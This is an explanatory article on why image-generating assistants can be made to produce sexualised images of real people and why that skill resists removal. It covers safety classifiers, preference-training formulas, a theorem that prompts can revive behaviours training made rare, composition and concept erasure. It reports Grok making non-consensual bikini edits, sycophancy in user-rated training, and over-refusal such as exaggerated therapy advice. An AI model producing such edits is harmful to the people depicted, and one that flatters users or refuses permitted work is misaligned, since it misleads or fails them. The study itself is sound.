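# Why AI systems trained to satisfy users can be made to produce sexualised images, and why that one skill is hard to remove

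## How an image-making assistant is built, and where a skill could be taken out

An image-making assistant produces pictures on request, either from a written description or by altering a photograph that the user uploads. Many people use one through a chatbot. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counts 4 billion new images a week across its products, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Developers train these assistants to give people what they ask for, and some assistants have produced sexualised images of real women and of children. The problem drew wide public attention in early 2026 because of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. When users uploaded a photograph of someone and asked, Grok altered it to show the person in underwear or a bikini, as the Oxford researcher Fedorczyk describes in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*.

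One proposed explanation is that if developers tune a model towards answers people like, it will tend to fulfil requests of every kind, including sexual ones, because people mostly reward getting what they asked for. The other is that nobody can remove the skill of drawing pornography and leave the rest of the model unchanged, because that skill uses the same parts of the model as drawing bodies, faces and clothes and understanding what words refer to. To judge either explanation, one has to know which part of the system does what.

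### Why a language model is involved in pictures

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given passage. In the older arrangement, the chatbot writes a description and passes it to a separate text-to-image model, which turns it into a picture. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 worked this way inside ChatGPT. In the newer arrangement, which OpenAI used for GPT-4o, the model that holds the conversation also makes the picture. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the image feature, describes GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as it builds a sentence.

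How hard the skill is to remove depends partly on how the assistant is built. If a separate text-to-image model makes the pictures, a developer can replace or alter it without changing the model that handles conversation. In GPT-4o, the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output) handle both conversation and images. OpenAI advertises that this lets the image feature draw on everything the model has learned.

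Qwen-Image-2.0, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a mixed design in which language models do two supporting jobs and another network draws the image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes that system's internal design at length. OpenAI does not disclose the internal design of its current image models, but it does describe the checks around them.

### One harmless edit, step by step

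Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of her adult sister on a beach and asks an assistant to turn the grey sky into a sunset. Suppose also that this assistant has the checks of ChatGPT Images 2.5 and the inner steps of Qwen-Image-2.0. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 and version 2.6 in November.

A language model first checks the request against the provider's rules and refuses it if it breaks any. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a second model then examines the text and the uploaded photograph, partly because harmless text and a harmless photograph can combine to produce a malicious edit. Models that label a request or a picture as allowed or not are called safety classifiers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a simpler classifier, available to outside programmers, that takes in text or images and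 returns a yes-or-no flag with a score for each category of harm. To detect known abuse images, OpenAI also uses hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of the upload with a library of fingerprints.

The assistant might have refused even this edit if the sister looked young. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image feature in March 2025, it did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children, so it needed a classifier to tell children from adults. It tuned that classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. OpenAI reported that in a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly identified 97% of the photorealistic children but only about 78% of the photorealistic adults.

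Next, a language model rewrites the request. In Qwen-Image-2.0, this model expands a short request for a new picture into a detailed description, adding lighting, materials and layout. For an edit, it stays closer to the user's words because the photograph already contains the detail.

The text encoder comes next. It turns the description into numbers the drawing network can use. The Qwen Team uses a model trained on pictures as well as language, so that "the sky" can refer to the sky in this photograph. A separate compressor reduces the photograph to a grid of numbers 16 times smaller in each direction, while preserving visual detail such as the sister's face. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which covers the previous version, says the photograph goes through both because the encoder captures what the scene means, the compressor captures what it looks like, and an edit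 has to respect both.

The network then starts drawing from a grid of random numbers, like static on an old television. During training, it processed real pictures with noise mixed in and learned to estimate the change that would lead from the noise to the picture. To make a new image, it estimates the change that would lead to a picture fitting the instruction, applies part of that change, and repeats. This procedure, called diffusion, takes 40 steps in the standard version of Qwen-Image-2.0 and 4 in a faster version that the team trained to imitate it. A decoder then expands the finished grid into an ordinary image.

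Before the user sees anything, OpenAI's monitoring model examines the result and can still block it. The sunset passes.

The edit was useful because the sister stayed recognisable while something else in the picture changed. An abusive edit depends on the same ability. OpenAI acknowledges that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events), including sexual ones.

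### What the training stages contribute

A model learns nearly everything it can draw in the first and longest stage of training, from pictures with captions. For the first Qwen-Image, the Qwen Team gathered billions of captioned pictures. About 55% were in a broad nature category that also included objects, interiors and food, 27% were designs and artworks, and 13% showed people. For the 2026 version, the team ran 950,000 steps of this general training and then 10,000 on hand-picked material. Judging roughly by step counts, little of the training is left for correcting what the model learned in the early stages.

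A model learns to follow instructions from a different kind of example, which combines a photograph, an instruction and the picture that should result. Such examples made up a tenth of the data early in the training of Qwen-Image-2.0 and three tenths later. A conversational model goes through a similar stage, in which it trains on written requests and good replies.

Preference training adjusts the model towards results that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. For Qwen-Image (2025), the model generated several pictures from one description, and annotators chose the best and the worst. Training then made the model more likely to produce pictures like the best and less likely to produce pictures like the worst. A further round used a reward model, which scores each picture automatically, and favoured pictures that scored above the average of their group.

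The claim about approval refers to this stage, and the details partly support it. Annotators compared pictures only with other pictures, so they could never prefer a refusal to draw. For the 2026 version, the Qwen Team trained five kinds of reward model, none of which scores whether the picture should be made. They cover beauty, agreement with the description, portraits, carrying out an edit, and leaving the rest of a photograph unchanged. The agreement model penalises any picture that omits or contradicts something the user specified.

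Preference training may not always push a model this way. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes another text-to-image model, credits the preference stage with making the model more harmless as well as more helpful. The result depends on which pictures the raters see and what they are told to favour. If a team leaves sexual requests out of its preference data, the model gets no direct reward for fulfilling them, although its general habit of following instructions may still carry over.

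Refusal training adjusts a model to decline certain requests. In the 2025 ChatGPT system, the conversational model received this training and served as what OpenAI calls a first line of defence, because it could decline to start the image generator. If the drawing network is separate and only the conversational model has had refusal training, the drawing network will attempt any description that reaches it.

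### Capability, willingness and access

A model's capability is what it can produce under some input, whether or not it normally does. Its willingness is how likely it is to produce something when a user asks in the ordinary way; the word does not imply that the model wants anything. Access is who can use the capability, which depends on accounts, age limits and the checks around the model.

OpenAI's handling of public figures shows the difference. The company tried to prevent DALL·E from making any picture of a public figure. It let GPT-4o users generate pictures of adult public figures, but tried to block particular uses, such as erotic content, and let public figures opt out.

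The Qwen Team makes a similar distinction, but uses it to improve its model. The team collects failures from tests and real users and sorts them by cause. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, they find or create more training data; if it has the capability but misread the request, they improve the rewriting module; if training rewarded the wrong thing, they adjust the rewards. A process like this would treat a skill removed on purpose the same as one missing by accident, so developers could restore it during routine improvements unless they had marked the gap as deliberate.

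Published safety figures usually measure the whole system, so they are hard to interpret as evidence about the model. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 364 prompts about erotic content, which were based on human testers' work. The system avoided producing a forbidden picture 97.1% of the time with the checks alone, and 97.9% with the conversational model's refusals added. The added refusals also lowered the share of permissible requests that went through, from 91.2% to 88.4%. Declining legitimate requests because they resemble forbidden ones is called over-refusal.

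OpenAI's newer figures, for Images 2.5, come from prompts written specifically to elicit forbidden pictures, so they do not reflect ordinary use. The more detailed of the two Images 2.5 models answered 87.7% of the prompts for hateful content with a harmless picture, but only 10.4% of those for sexual content. The system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and 0.52% ended in a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The blocked category covers every case in which the user saw no image, and OpenAI does not separate requests stopped before drawing from pictures stopped afterwards. Protection against sexual images in this system therefore rests mostly on blocking, but the figures do not measure how much sexual material the model could draw without it.

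### Four places to intervene

Skill-specific exclusion means removing one capability while leaving the others unchanged. A developer who does not want a model to make a certain kind of picture can intervene at four places. Only the two that act on the capability itself could achieve skill-specific exclusion.

| Place | What the developer changes | What the change acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which pictures and captions the model learns from | Capability, before it forms |
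| Finished weights | The numbers inside the trained model | Capability, after it has formed |
| Trained behaviour | How the model responds to a request | Willingness |
| Checks around the model | Which requests reach the model and which pictures reach the user | Access |

For Images 2.5, OpenAI works on the data and on the checks, and lists no change to the finished weights among its measures. It says only that classifiers help to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive material in the data, including explicit material. The Qwen Team used a filter to remove sexual, violent and other offensive pictures in the first of seven rounds of data selection. In the sixth, it added realistic portraits and pictures of celebrities to improve the model's portraits. The same selection process therefore removed sexual pictures and made the model better at drawing real people.

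Filtering the picture data also doesn't change what the text encoder has already learned. In both Qwen models, the encoder was trained earlier on language and pictures, and the team keeps it frozen, meaning unchanged, while the drawing network learns. The encoder therefore keeps whatever it learned about sexual words and their meanings, even if the drawing network's training pictures contain nothing sexual. Experiments would be needed to show whether the drawing network can use that information.

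The measures also differ in who can undo them. OpenAI's image models are closed-weight, so users can reach them only through the company's service, which includes the checks. The first Qwen-Image is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without a provider's checks. The downloaded model keeps the effects of any changes the developer made to its training data or weights, and of any refusal training applied to that model, but the new owner can train it further.

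### Which pictures are at issue

The harmful pictures do not all fall under "pornography", a word that suggests one clearly bounded skill to remove. A sexualised image presents a person sexually, with or without nudity. Fedorczyk's examples from the Grok case include bikinis, transparent clothing and suggestive poses, much of which would not count as pornography in the usual sense of sexually explicit material.

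Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or intimate pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. The law has tended to cover sharing before making. In the United Kingdom, as Fedorczyk recounts, Parliament criminalised sharing intimate images without consent in 2023, while the offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes came with an Act of 2025 and took effect only after the Grok scandal.

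CSAM is child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material where the law defines it that way. The legal definition is still changing. In April 2026 OpenAI called for the United States to update its laws to deal with AI-generated and altered CSAM, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). Detection tools already treat CSAM as distinct from adult material. For example, the classifier sold by the company Hive gives separate scores for pornography and for CSAM.

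These categories only partly overlap with pornography. An explicit drawing of an invented adult is pornography but harms no identifiable person, while a picture of a colleague in a bikini may contain nothing explicit and still be abusive because she never agreed to it. Consent isn't visible in a picture. The same image can be a joke between partners or an attack by a stranger, so no filter on training data can sort pictures by whether the person shown agreed to them. Removing explicit nudity from a model completely would deprive its users of lawful adult material, and the model could still put a real woman in a bikini.

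## What theory says about pleasing users and removing a single skill

Researchers describe preference training with a short formula that can be used to calculate how much willingness to comply remains after raters have favoured refusal. No comparable formula exists for removing a skill, but small experiments and some geometry show why removal is difficult.

### The objective of preference training

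*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for training a model on people's preferences. The developer starts with a model that already follows instructions. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. The gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

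The developer then trains the model to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalises moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the trained model may give the same high-scoring answer every time.

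The best possible solution has a simple form. For a request x and an answer y,

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. One can check this by putting the solution back into the objective. For any trained model, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of that model from the solution. The model has no influence on the first term, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the model matches the solution exactly.

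The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, even if the number is very negative. So if the starting model could give an answer, a finite penalty makes that answer rarer but not impossible. An answer that the starting model could never give stays impossible, however high its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the rewards as evidence, and finite evidence cannot bring a belief's probability down to zero.

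This proves little on its own, because a language model assigns some tiny probability to almost any string of characters, including pages of gibberish that no user will ever see. The size of the remaining probability is what matters in practice.

### How much compliance is left

Suppose a user asks for a sexualised picture of a named woman, and the starting model would either comply or refuse, each half the time. Z(x) cancels out in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the odds of compliance after training are the starting odds multiplied by exp(−a), where a is the reward advantage of refusing, in units of β.

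| Advantage of refusing, in units of β | Share of requests fulfilled | Fulfilled per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 269,000 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 6,700 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 45 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.002 |

An advantage of 5 still leaves about 6,700 pictures per million requests, a 0.67% chance per request. A user can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt were independent, 104 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

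The advantage also depends on how the user words the request. The reward model was trained on a limited set of examples, so the advantage it gives refusal may be much smaller when a request is unlike them. If rewording cuts the advantage from 5 to 1, compliance rises 40-fold, to 27%. The starting odds may shift too, because the starting model also responds to wording.

Developers can increase the advantage by lowering β or by repeating the training, each time starting from the latest model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds are equivalent to dividing β by k. Three rounds would turn an advantage of 5 into one of 15, and about 0.3 requests in a million would succeed. As β approaches zero, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), all the probability moves to the highest-reward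 answers among those the starting model could give. For a given wording, then, preference training can bring refusal arbitrarily close to certain, so the formula does not support the claim that this kind of training must leave a model likely to comply.

However, lowering β also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that training on a learned approximation of people's preferences, rather than a perfect measure, causes a loss that grows as the approximation's errors grow and as β shrinks. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores compliance above refusal by β for some unusual wording. The trained model then complies 73% of the time. If the developer divides β by three to strengthen refusals elsewhere, compliance on that wording rises to 95%.

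These percentages are not forecasts for a real product. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistants, trained some of the first assistants of this type. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its researchers Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the penalty weight at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. If the formula held exactly, that weight would turn a reward gap of 1 into odds of e^1000 to one, which no training run approaches. Training stops long before the optimum, so the willingness that remains depends heavily on when the developer stops and on how well the model generalises from its examples. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that the common training algorithms only approximate the objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that, on a safety task and a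 summarising task, two widely used algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below the theoretical limit, while generating many answers and keeping the best one came close to it.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The formula works the same way whatever the reward measures, so the outcome depends on what the raters favour. Bai and colleagues found that two reasonable instructions to raters can conflict.

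The researchers collected two sets of judgements from paid workers. In one, workers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse one. The researchers then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%.

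Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data scored far below chance on the other set. Guessing would have scored about 50% on the harmlessness test. The model trained only on helpfulness did much worse because, when a request was harmful, it tended to score the more harmful answer higher. This is the best theoretical support for the claim about approval. It shows that a model trained to score helpfulness is not neutral about harmful requests, even if its training data contained none.

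The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness eased when the training set contained judgements of both, and it eased most for large models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness examples ten times their original weight, the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest, with 52 billion, lost 1.5%. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply a different standard to each.

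Among the assistants trained with these rewards, people found it far easier to get harmful answers from the purely helpful ones than from those trained on both sets, which were still very helpful. Anthropic's later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with purely helpful assistants and trained them further to make them harmless.

Harmlessness training also went wrong. Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising a user to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because a flat refusal earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, since the model only has to recognise that a request is harmful. Their data made the problem worse because the workers always picked the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a good reply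 to a bad request. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

### Whose approval counts

The objection that training for approval need not produce a model that answers sexual requests is largely right, because raters can reward refusal. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used language models as judges for several tasks. One judge was told to decide whether a response was harmful, for instance because it was offensive or helped with something illegal. Another was told to predict which of two answers readers of the discussion site Reddit would upvote. Using the same mathematics, a developer could train very different assistants from the two judges' verdicts.

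The claim therefore holds only for approval by the person making the request. A man who asks for a picture of his colleague undressed will probably rate the picture well and a refusal badly. His colleague bears the harm but isn't asked to rate the result. Paid raters can be instructed to consider that harm, whereas a thumbs-up button in the app records only whether the user liked the response. Training on users' ratings clearly pushes a model towards producing such pictures, but how much difference this makes in trained models has to be tested by experiment.

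A network that only draws, like the one in the Qwen models, cannot reply in words, so a refusal starts with zero probability in the formula and no reward can make it appear. Preference training could at most shift the network towards harmless pictures, such as a clothed figure when the user asked for a nude one. This would require raters to favour pictures that ignore part of a sexual request, but Qwen-Image-2.0's agreement model rewards pictures that follow the whole request.

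### A theorem about prompts

Even when refusal has a large advantage, a user can choose what to type. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, if several assumptions hold, there is always a prompt that will bring back a behaviour that training has made rare.

Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of two parts, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved part has a weight α, which is its share of the model's output before anyone types anything. Every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. Whatever the prompt, the badly behaved part's average score must be at or below some negative value γ. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, meaning that their predictions for the next sentence differ on average by more than a fixed amount,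 d, however much text has gone before. (Wolf and colleagues call this amount β, but it is unrelated to the β in preference training.) Finally, the model's weights must stay fixed while people use it.

If all of this holds, then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as its worse part. The prompt needs at most about

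(1/d) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The logarithm of 1/α is what makes the result striking. Making the bad behaviour a million times rarer adds only 13.8/d sentences to the bound. From experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and d at between 5 and 20 for two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. With α at about 15 in a billion, d at 5 and ε at 0.1, the bound comes to a little over four sentences.

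Preference training with finite rewards leaves α above zero, which is all the theorem requires. The theorem does not apply when α is exactly zero. This is one reason to want to remove a capability instead of discouraging its use.

The assumptions are demanding, though. Nobody can split a real model into a good part and a bad part, so for their experiments Wolf and colleagues trained a separate model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. With it they found that a Llama 2 chat model lost its trained behaviour after about three sentences, roughly the number they had predicted. That is decent evidence that the mechanism exists in language models, at least for traits like agreeableness, but the tests did not involve pictures. The theory also assumes that the bad part behaves badly after every possible prompt. This fits a fixed persona better than it fits drawing sexualised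 images, which a model might do in one context and not in another.

Wolf and colleagues note that, under their formula, the better trained a model is, the longer the prompt needed to undo the training, so limiting prompt length could help. If the developer puts its own instructions before every conversation, the prompt length required in the proof grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps less. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds only about 1.4 sentences to the required length when d is 5. However, the estimate of d was about five times smaller for a model without preference training than for the trained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may make a behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

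In an image-making assistant, the theorem applies at most to the conversational model that decides whether to draw. It does not cover a separate safety classifier that inspects the request or the finished picture, because the classifier is outside the mixture. The classifier may still block a prompt that gets past the conversational model.

### Combining what a model learned separately

Removing the capability itself would avoid the problem of leftover willingness. Leaving the unwanted pictures out of the training data may not remove it, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately into a kind of picture it never saw. This ability is called composition. Image models would be of little use without it, since nobody could collect training pictures for every combination users might request.

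Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied composition using simple pictures they could control completely. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. They trained a small diffusion model on four of these, chosen so that the model could learn what changing each property does. The model received a code for the three properties instead of a written description, so a poor text encoder could not confuse the results. The researchers then asked the model for the four combinations it had never seen.

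The model first learned to draw the combinations in its training data, then the new ones that differed from a training example in one property, and last the one that differed in two, a small blue triangle. By about the 20th pass through the data, it could draw blue versions of the nearer new combinations. It became able to draw the small blue triangle quite suddenly, at around the 40th pass.

The combined ability appears suddenly because it requires several abilities at once. Okawa and colleagues counted a picture as correct only if its shape, colour and size were all right, so they scored it by multiplying the three probabilities. A model that gets each property right half the time gets all three right 12.5% of the time. At 95% for each, it gets all three right 86% of the time. The model may therefore show almost no ability to make the combination for a long while, then gain it quickly as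 it learns the last property. A developer who tests for a forbidden combination early in training, or in a smaller model, could find no sign of it and wrongly conclude that the finished model can't produce it.

The same logic applies to real people. A training set might contain nude pictures of models who agreed to pose and ordinary press photographs of a politician. If a developer deletes every nude picture of the politician, the model still learns from the other pictures what nudity and the politician look like, and its training prepares it to combine the two. For the same reason, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, argue that leaving out abuse images alone is not enough, and test leaving out all images of children instead.

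Some limits on composition help the developer. A model can only combine what it has learned. If no training picture shows some piece of explicit anatomy, the model cannot learn it from photographs of clothed people and has to guess. Okawa and colleagues also found that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a concept. In their set-up, about 10 examples were enough for the model to start changing colour, but it needed more to learn to change shape. They conclude that a filter may not have to be perfect, as long as it brings the number of remaining examples below the threshold. That is still a strict requirement for a very large dataset. If the dataset contains 10 million explicit pictures and the filter misses one in a thousand, 10,000 are left.

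A model can also fail to learn two properties separately. When Okawa and colleagues trained a model on four combinations that did not cleanly separate the properties, it drew small triangles when asked for circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases it overwrote what the model had already learned. Large models fail in similar ways. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight text-to-image model, struggled to draw pandas in unusual colours and changed the background or lighting instead, probably because its training data showed pandas in only one colour scheme. A skill that appears in the data in only one setting might likewise stay tied to that setting. But web pictures show people in many kinds of clothing, poses and places, so bodies and faces are among the least likely things for a model to learn in only one combination.

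It is uncertain how far the shapes experiment applies to commercial systems. Okawa and colleagues compare their small model to a laboratory mouse and warn against assuming that its results apply directly to large models. They repeated part of the work on photographs of celebrities, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties, and the pattern held only partly. The safest reading is that the experiment proves composition can undo the deletion of a combination, but tests on larger models are needed to show how often this happens.

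### What erasing one concept does to its neighbours

Developers can also try to remove a concept after training. This is difficult because skills share internal features, so changing one skill changes another, a problem called entanglement. A simplified geometric picture shows how this happens.

Inside a network, each word or patch of a picture is a long list of numbers. One can think of the list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Concepts often correspond roughly to directions in this space, so that the further an arrow extends in the direction for "red", the redder the object it represents. Call the direction for the unwanted concept v, and give it length 1. For any arrow x, the product x·v measures how much of the concept x contains. To erase the concept, one subtracts that amount:

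x becomes x − (x·v)v

Afterwards no arrow has any component along v. If the arrows for all other concepts were at right angles to v, they would not change, and the developer would have achieved skill-specific exclusion.

A related concept, such as swimwear, has an arrow u that also has length 1 but lies at an angle to v. The cosine of that angle measures their similarity, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. If the cosine is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, then in two dimensions v could be (1, 0) and u could be (0.6, 0.8). Erasing v sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, 0.8), so the swimwear arrow keeps 0.8 of its length. In general, an arrow whose cosine with v is c keeps √(1 − c²) of its length, which is about 0.95 at a cosine of 0.3 and about 0.44 at 0.9.

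The formula also shows why removal can be incomplete. A developer has to estimate v from examples and may get it slightly wrong. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, erasing it leaves 0.44 of the unwanted concept in place, so the model keeps part of the skill. Erasing several directions at once can catch the remainder, but it does more damage to neighbouring concepts such as swimwear, life drawing or pictures of breastfeeding. A concept with a cosine of 0.3 to each of four perpendicular directions loses as much when all four are erased as a concept with a cosine of 0.6 to a single erased direction.

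This picture is also mildly encouraging, because two random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.03, so erasing one barely affects the other. Pictures of unrelated things, such as bridges and teapots, should be unharmed. The damage should fall on whatever resembles the erased concept, and a test that measures only average picture quality could miss it. Filtering the training data can have a similar effect. When Creţu and colleagues left children out of the training data, the model's pictures of a "woman", a "mother" and a "playground" changed as well.

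The linear picture can fail in several ways, and not all of them make removal harder. A concept may not be a single direction. If the network represents nudity differently in a painting, a medical diagram and a photograph, or spreads it over many layers, no single subtraction removes it. Losing length may also matter less than it seems, because many networks rescale their arrows to a standard length between layers. That would stretch the shortened swimwear arrow back to 1, but it would still point about 37 degrees away from the original, and it might or might not have the same effect on later layers.

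Angles at one layer are also a poor guide to what happens in later layers. Two concepts can be perpendicular at one layer and still depend on the same later components, such as those that render skin. Damaging those components impairs both concepts, even though their cosine was zero. Later layers may also be able to rebuild an erased concept from its neighbours, because 0.8 of "swimwear" and most of "body" remain. So the geometry makes entanglement plausible but doesn't show how severe it is in any particular model. Measuring that requires erasing a concept and testing how the others change.

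### Consent, identity and age

Even if a developer overcame all these difficulties, the model could still put a stranger in a bikini, because that edit needs no pornographic ability. The model has to keep the face recognisable, estimate the shape of the body under clothes, and draw skin and fabric in matching light. It can learn all of these abilities from ordinary holiday and fashion photographs, and clothes shops want them so that customers can see themselves in a swimsuit before buying it. As in the shapes experiment, every part of the picture is common in the training data and only the combination is new.

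A filter on training data cannot sort pictures by consent, and neither can the other methods. Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself with an instruction to show her in a bikini, and a man who copied the photograph from her social media page uploads it with the same instruction. The model receives identical inputs, and the two results will be equally good. A reward model scores only a request and an answer, and erasure changes only the numbers inside the network. Because nothing these methods take in differs between the two cases, they must treat both the same way, even with more data or a larger model.

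The same is true of identity. Creţu and colleagues define misuse as a game that a user wins if the finished picture has certain properties. If the user wants a picture of a particular child, that child's identity is one of those properties, and checking it requires comparing the picture with an actual person. The network can draw a detailed face without any record of whether it belongs to a real person. When the user supplies the photograph, the likeness comes from the upload, so removing a person from the training data does not protect them from this kind of edit.

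Age is partly visible, which makes it easier to handle but also easier to get wrong. A classifier can estimate how old someone looks, but a 17-year-old may look 20. OpenAI allows for this by treating doubtful cases as children, which means turning away some adults. An invented character has no date of birth, so the only evidence of age is the character's appearance and the user's description.

A user's wording sometimes shows that the person pictured is someone else, as when the user writes "my colleague". Refusal training can make use of such words, but a user can leave them out. To tell the woman from the man who copied her photograph, the provider then needs information from outside the picture, such as proof that the account holder is the person shown, or a list of people who have opted out, like the one OpenAI offered public figures. Without it, the provider can only allow both edits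 or refuse both, and refusing both also takes the feature away from the clothes shop's customers.

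## Experiments on training models with user approval

Researchers have tested parts of the claim about user approval, mostly on models that produce only text, but nobody appears to have published a direct test. For that, researchers would train one image-making assistant on its users' ratings and an otherwise identical one without them, then count how often each fulfils requests for sexualised pictures of real people.

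### What people reward in a written answer

Much of this research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistants. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful.

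Counting how often answers agree with users can mislead, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. Its judgements matched the human majority's in 92% of 299 test cases. They then applied it to three collections of human choices.

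| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement is real but small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right.

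The collections differ more when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment the difference was −2.3, so annotators there slightly preferred the answer that pushed back. Chatbot Arena is the collection in which people vote on answers to their own questions, so its larger difference fits the idea that the risk comes from approval by the person asking. But the collections also contain different questions, which could explain part of the gap.

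A slight preference can grow during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 pleasant-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write marking instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model to score well with a judge that followed these instructions, and another to score well with a judge that favoured the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 at step 10.

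The researchers chose those 20 values because they expected them to cause trouble. When they tried 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions. Wrongful agreement also depends on the prompt, not only on training. Across 14 finished models, putting a one-paragraph user profile before the question raised it by 7 points on average.

### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test with real users. It was done at Meta with the company's own chatbot, whose users can attach a heart to an answer and do so for about one answer in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which ones would get a heart.

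The team then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the predicted heart had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The team assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The second version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more. The 28% gain is a rise from about 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million answers.

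The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward, which compensated only partly. Predicted hearts and safety were negatively correlated, and both heart-trained versions scored lower on safety than the first version. Helpfulness scores also fell, by 4% in the second version and 16% in the third.

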